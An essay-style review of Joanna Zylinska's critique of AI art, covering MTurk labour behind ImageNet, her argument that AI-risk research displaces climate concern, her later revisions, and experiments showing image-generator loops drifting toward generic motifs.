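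Zylinska also says that the project "returns agency and pleasure to the workers", though she quotes none of the 100. Another work she discusses, Nick Thurston's *Of the Subcontract* (2013), gives a better idea of what such workers think. It is a book of poems that he commissioned through MTurk and printed with the payment for each. One of the poets asks, "Would you do work for this measly amount?"

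Her idea had close precedents. For *outsourced views*, Yuri Pattison commissioned MTurk workers to photograph or film the view from the window nearest their workspace. *The Disappearance of the Working Class from the Cinematic Screen* dates the project to 2013–2014. For *View from the Window at Work* (2016), Mandiberg paid workers 25 cents each for a picture from the window of the room where they worked, and arranged hundreds of the pictures in a grid. Chapter 10 surveys art made with MTurk but mentions neither of them, which is awkward in a book that objects so strongly to repetition.

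### MTurk and the labelling of ImageNet

MTurk workers also labelled ImageNet, the database behind Paglen's wall of photographs. Zylinska writes that ImageNet began as 10,000 labelled images in twenty classes, which its makers launched with a modest poster in 2009, and that it took off after they hired 50,000 MTurk workers in 2007. That order can't be right, since her dates put the hiring two years before the launch of the small database it was supposed to expand.

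The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, gives a different date. Her *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things* (Li, 2010) says that the team discovered crowdsourcing in summer 2008. ImageNet had no images in July of that year and 3 million by December. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) gives a looser range of 2007 to 2010 for the work of 49,000 people in 167 countries, so Zylinska's number of workers is about right. 2008 is the better date for the start of the labelling because Li gave it much closer to the events and backed it with monthly figures.

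Zylinska also seems to be mistaken that the first version of ImageNet was small. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to collect an average of 500 to 1,000 images for most of 80,000 categories. Zylinska may have been thinking of PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with twenty classes that inspired ImageNet's annual competition.

These corrections strengthen her point about hidden labour. The team collected candidate pictures from the internet, but in a sample of mammal categories only about a quarter showed the right animal, so people had to check them. Li assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidates each, and three people checking every picture at two pictures a second. One person doing all this checking without a break would have needed about 19 years. MTurk workers were essential to ImageNet from the beginning, while Zylinska says only that they helped it grow.

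### The Anthropocene imperative

In chapters 2 and 3, Zylinska extends her suspicion of Silicon Valley from art to AI research in general. She also uses "AI" to mean "Anthropocene imperative", the demand that humans respond to the climate crisis and related crises of life while there is still time. The Anthropocene is a name for a geological epoch in which human activity has changed the planet irreversibly.

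Zylinska claims that AI research, with its fears and hopes about superintelligent machines, looks like a "displacement activity", something people do to avoid a more pressing problem. Investors worry that robots will wipe out humanity, or hope that AI will save it, while rising seas threaten the Californian headquarters of Google and Facebook. She thinks AI researchers treat climate change as something that technology will eventually fix, though she doesn't accuse them of denying it.

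Zylinska's main evidence comes from the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks. In chapter 3 she quotes his account of its founding meeting in 2014, where participants agreed to pay attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but made it their "first major goal" to "help make AI-safety research mainstream". Tegmark's reasons were that many experts expected AI to have the greater impact within decades, and that it might also provide technology for limiting climate change.

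This is hard to reconcile with chapter 2, where Zylinska reports Tegmark as saying that worrying about AI now would distract from research, and that engineers will have a solution ready when they need one. But in *Life 3.0*, Tegmark compares humanity to ants whose hill lies in the path of a hydroelectric project, and writes that the "beneficial-AI movement" wants to keep people out of that position. Andrew Anthony of *The Observer* summed up the book as a call to act now. Zylinska seems to have credited Tegmark with the view of sceptics such as the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. The mistake does little harm to chapter 3, where her argument depends on Tegmark putting AI first.

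The obvious reply to Zylinska is that people can work on climate change and AI risk at once. A climate scientist doesn't stop work because a computer scientist takes up AI safety, and the institute's founders didn't propose to ignore the climate. Zylinska is right that climate change was already doing damage when she wrote, while much of the talk about AI wiping out humanity was speculative. This makes climate change urgent, but a more distant danger can also need years of preparation.

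AI could still draw money and public attention away from the climate, since both are limited. To show that it has, Zylinska would need an example of a donor or government doing less about climate change because of AI, and she gives none. Leonardo Impett offers her some support in *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of Tegmark's book. He points to the wealthy industrialists in AI safety and denies that the movement grew up naturally among worried engineers. This is evidence about who backs the movement, but not about whether AI has diverted money or attention from the climate.

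Zylinska sees the same evasion in art about the climate. *The Climate Clock*, by a Montreal studio that lists Google among its partners, counts down to the dates when global warming will reach 1.5°C and 2°C. When she was writing, it showed 14 and 27 years left, respectively. She thinks such displays soothe people by turning a catastrophe into neat digits and suggesting there is plenty of time. A countdown could just as easily alarm them, and she doesn't report how viewers reacted.

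## Reviews, text-to-image generators and Zylinska's revisions, 2021 to 2026

Burlington Contemporary, an online art journal, reviewed the book favourably. Other books had already warned general readers about unchecked AI, and the reviewer praised Zylinska's "surgical precision" in taking apart the arguments of artists, ethicists and technologists. The review also supports her criticism of the portraits. A generated face depends on thousands of unseen algorithmic decisions, some of which become political when narrow training data leads to unequal representation of skin tones or leaves out disabilities.

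The reviewer fairly objects that Zylinska gives little weight to how these works change people's ideas of art or establish new mediums. Tyka's portraits may be repetitive as a set of faces, but he also had to work out how to get a print-sized picture from networks that could only make small ones. New mediums often begin with works that mainly show what the medium can do. The portraits are therefore weak evidence about what artists would eventually do with neural networks, though this doesn't make them any better as art.

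Grba (2021) calls the book a "multifaceted theoretical discussion" and aims to extend it and similar books by looking at the poetic and expressive side of experimental AI art. *The Infrastructure of Dislocated Reality*, a 2026 text from the Academy of Fine Arts in Prague, quotes the book's comparison with Candy Crush to describe the glossy AI pictures that fill online platforms. It then points to a "rich landscape" of art beneath them, some of which borrows the glossy look to take it apart.

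### How Zylinska revised her view

Zylinska began to qualify the book's argument soon after publication. In the interview *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent* (Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann, 2021), she said that the book came from "a place of fascination" and that she didn't reject AI as a technology. She still objected to art that repeats the same thing, but she also distrusted the ideal of absolute novelty, which she associated with Silicon Valley. She pointed out that Boris Johnson and Donald Trump had also left the established path, so a break with routine isn't valuable in itself.

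She also told Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that "we don't know" whether machines will be able to reflect on ethical and political questions. In the book she had written that such reflection would be uniquely human. The later position is easier to defend, and it does little to weaken her argument, because people would still be responsible for how they use machines.

Text-to-image generators became widely available in 2022. Talking to Vertedor in December 2023, Zylinska described the earlier GAN pictures as something between a screensaver and a kitsch visualisation for a meditation app, but said that the field was "now maturing". She had used a GAN herself to remake the stills from Chris Marker's *La Jetée* for her film *A Gift of the World (Oedipus on the Jetty)* (2021). She also used GPT-2, an early language model, to generate a new script from the opening line. She liked the results because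 they were full of glitches.

Her main revision is *After AI Art* (2024), which calls the 2020 book "polemical" and says it is time to move on from the first-wave works and from critics' judgements of them, including her own. She still finds the works garish and still thinks they rest on a conservative idea of art. But she now says that choosing the training data, adjusting the model and selecting the results involved "a significant degree of human artistic agency", which is hard to reconcile with calling the pictures mindless. Some of this account comes from her essay in *Science*, "Art in the age of artificial intelligence" (July 2023).

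Zylinska's evidence that the field has matured is weaker than it looks. She admits that she relies more on recent documents about AI art than on particular works. The two documents are a 2022 report by the Oxford Internet Institute, based on interviews with artists and scholars, and a position paper by the Creative AI Lab, of which she is a member.

The works Zylinska does describe come mostly from a 2023–2024 exhibition at Science Gallery London. Mimi Onuoha showed cartoons of the homes of anonymous workers who tag data for AI, and Wesley Goatley put smart speakers on piles of soil. These are similar in spirit to the works by Paglen and McCarthy that Zylinska praised in 2020, and Onuoha's subject is nearly the same as that of *View from the Window*. They suggest that more artists were making the kind of art she liked, but we can't tell from them whether the art she disliked had improved.

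*After AI Art* also restates her view of creativity, which she now calls "a property of systems", some of which include humans. This fits her post-humanism, since a painter with a brush, a teacher and a tradition is such a system. It also makes the old question of whether computers can be creative harder to dismiss, since some systems may have creativity and others may lack it. In a note, Zylinska even cites Boden's definition with approval because it doesn't restrict creativity to humans.

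Zylinska would rather ask what kinds of creative work people want to value, and which social, educational and technical conditions would sustain it. She answers briefly that art matters as "a form of excess", and that making it is often as important as the finished work. This is a reason to keep art schools and public galleries open, but it doesn't help a funder with limited money choose between them.

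Her distrust of corporate "AI ethics" hasn't changed. In the interview with Vertedor, she complains that a technology company can tick a box by showing that it has considered bias or hate speech and then carry on as before. She expects more from regulation and policy. *After AI Art* argues for "ethics, full stop", which for her includes asking whose idea of a good life is being applied and how to settle competing ideas of the good.

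### Pixel flowers and early cinema

Zylinska went further in *Bio-AI* (2025), an article about immersive installations. Her main example is Refik Anadol, who fills huge screens with flowing, AI-generated shapes that resemble plants and corals. Critics have dismissed his works as lava lamps and screensavers, much as she had dismissed the early GAN pictures. She now argues that his works can create "data animism", in which moving pixels seem alive and make viewers feel more alive too.

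The argument relies on a comparison with early cinema. Films such as Edison's *Boxing Cats* (1894) had almost no story, and people went to see things move. Zylinska thinks cinema has since become more private and story-based, and that AI installations have taken over its older role of moving a crowd together. This partly answers the Burlington reviewer's objection, because Zylinska now asks what a new medium does to its audience before judging it by the standards of older art.

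The evidence about audiences is no better than it was in 2020. Zylinska saw absorbed viewers as pacified then, but in 2025 she thinks they might come to feel responsible for the living world and for the technology that imitates it. She supports both readings with her own observations and with theory, and the same swaying crowd would be consistent with either. She qualifies the later claim, writing that the step from sensation to understanding "will most likely only be taken by very few".

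She also remains suspicious of the industry. Anadol's images of rainforests depend on servers that use a lot of energy, and she asks whether the language and logic behind one of his projects resemble the carbon offsetting of big technology companies. She says some installations are only "vapid spectacle or corporate branding". In an endnote, she describes her earlier work, mainly the 2020 book, as "an unsparing critique" of early AI art, and explains that she now looks for possibilities, however minor, from within a society that already depends on the technology. She had also looked for such possibilities in *Diffused Seeing* (2024), an article on how generative AI changes the relationship between seeing and understanding.

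Anna Ridler's *Mosaic Virus* (2018–2019) is a better example for Zylinska than Anadol's work. Ridler spent a year training a GAN on 10,000 photographs of tulips that she had taken and labelled herself. The price of Bitcoin controls the stripes on the generated petals. During the seventeenth-century Dutch tulip mania, buyers paid extra for striped petals without knowing that a virus caused them, so the changing stripes connect one speculative bubble with another. Viewers need to know about the Bitcoin price to understand the work, as they need the story behind Paglen's portraits. Still, Ridler made it with a first-wave technique in the years the book covers, and its endless variations have a purpose.

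### Do the pictures really come out the same?

A GAN trained only on faces will produce only faces, so it is easy to criticize as repetitive. Text-to-image generators are a harder test of that criticism because they accept almost any description. Zylinska describes their output as an "averaging of possibilities", a phrase she also used for the GAN works.

This is misleading for GANs, because the average of a thousand faces is a blur that a discriminator would reject. It is closer to the truth for diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, a network estimates what the clean picture would be. Because training penalises squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the pictures that could lie behind the noise, given the prompt. Early on, many pictures fit, so the estimate is blurred. The program moves only part of the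 way towards it and estimates again. Fewer pictures now fit, so the average is sharper, and after enough steps a single detailed picture remains. The final pictures vary with the starting noise and are not averages, though common kinds of picture come up more often than rare ones.

Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau tested where this tendency leads when nobody intervenes. They connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes images. The generator made a picture from a prompt, LLaVA captioned it, and the generator made a new picture from the caption. This cycle ran for 100 rounds. According to the abstract, as posted by the Hacker News user bikenaga, they ran 700 such chains from diverse prompts, at seven settings of "temperature", which controls how random a model's choices are.

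All the chains drifted towards the same few kinds of picture. The researchers counted 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, and called the result "visual elevator music". Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) lists atmospheric cityscapes, grandiose buildings and pastoral landscapes. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer towards the generic*, the drift recurred with four image generators and four captioning models, with longer prompts and with more randomness. In chains of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds and sometimes jumped to another generic motif several hundred later.

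Hintze attributes this largely to the training data, because the models learned from millions of images and what these have in common is "what we take pictures of". The captions probably contribute too. If a picture shows a woman mending a net beside a half-built boat, but the caption mentions only a woman and a boat by the sea, the generator has to fill in the rest and will tend to produce a typical seaside scene. The next caption describes that scene, so the net does not return in later images.

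A second experiment found that such loops settle quickly. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) started loops either from text or from photographs of faces showing different emotions. The researchers turned each generated image into a list of numbers with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and compared the lists $a$ and $b$ from consecutive rounds by their cosine similarity:

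$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, it was generally above 0.75 from the second round on, except in loops that started from text about happiness. It measures how little a picture changes from one round to the next, so it can't be used to test Hintze and his colleagues' finding that loops with different starting points end up alike.

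Their result is the best support so far for Zylinska's complaint, and it comes from systems that didn't exist when she made it. But it applies most directly to systems running without human intervention. An artist who sees a third lighthouse can stop, change the prompt or throw the picture away. In his face works, Klingemann also feeds the output of one network into another and back again, but he trains the networks on collections he has chosen and keeps only the results that interest him. The experiment doesn't measure how far such selection prevents the drift.

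Repetition can also be deliberate. In *After AI Art*, Zylinska reports the artist and theorist Frieder Nake's view that with generated art "the entire set is the work" and each picture is only an instance of it. On this view, resemblance within a set of faces is no more a flaw than resemblance within a set of musical variations. The critic has to judge whether the set as a whole is worth looking at, and Ridler's tulips pass that test more easily than a thousand unrelated portraits.

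### Artists as the source of the data

In 2020 Zylinska thought that technology companies gained mainly good publicity from AI art, and the exploited workers in her account were MTurk workers. Text-to-image generators gave artists a more direct grievance, because companies trained the models on pictures by artists and photographers, often without asking, and then sold a service that could compete with them.

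Zylinska later told Vertedor that AI companies had "plundered human and natural resources, without care or remuneration". In *After AI Art* she says that the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney promise "more" and "faster", and that this devalues art as something people do without regard to productivity. In *In Conversation*, she told Pacovsky that image generators still depend on the photographs used to train them, but that these photographs are now hidden in the data like "a shadow, a ghost".

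In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in California over the use of artists' work to train image generators. In August 2024 the judge let their main copyright claims go forward, finding them plausible but not deciding whether the training was lawful.

The Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in January 2024. Of the illustrators who replied, 26 per cent said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 37 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, so the figures for all illustrators could be lower. The results support Zylinska's concern for artists' livelihoods, but they are much weaker evidence for her original claim that gallery art made with AI works as advertising, because a publisher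 can replace an illustrator with Midjourney without having seen Klingemann's work.

US copyright law still requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture for which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author. The court left room for people to claim works they make with the help of AI. Because it was interpreting a statute about who can own rights, its decision does not rule out the idea that creativity belongs to systems, or that a picture can come from a mixture of people, programs and training data.

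### The premise that AI was narrow

Zylinska wrote the book when AI systems were good at recognising patterns within narrow tasks, and she treated general AI as remote. But by late 2026, general-purpose models could carry out long tasks on their own as agents, and they had proved major open conjectures in mathematics.

The change most weakens her claim that worry about advanced AI is a displacement activity, which was more persuasive when powerful AI seemed distant. Climate change is no less urgent now, but people who spent the 2010s preparing for more capable machines look less like they were avoiding a real problem.

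Her suggestion that machine creativity amounts to repetition is also less convincing now, at least as a general claim. The proof of an open conjecture is new and valuable, and can be surprising, so it meets Boden's criteria. This doesn't show that the same models make original pictures. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a system can try many approaches and discard those that fail. There is no comparable test for a painting, and the systems that produced the lighthouses in Hintze's experiment had no basis for rejecting them.

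The post-humanist part of the book never depended on the premise. If humans have always developed together with their tools, that remains true whether the latest tool labels photographs or proves theorems. Her questions about who pays for the art, whose pictures train the models and who labels the data didn't depend on it either, and they matter to more people as models become more capable. She even assumed fairly capable machines when she defended public galleries and art schools, granting that machines could replace artists in some of their work.
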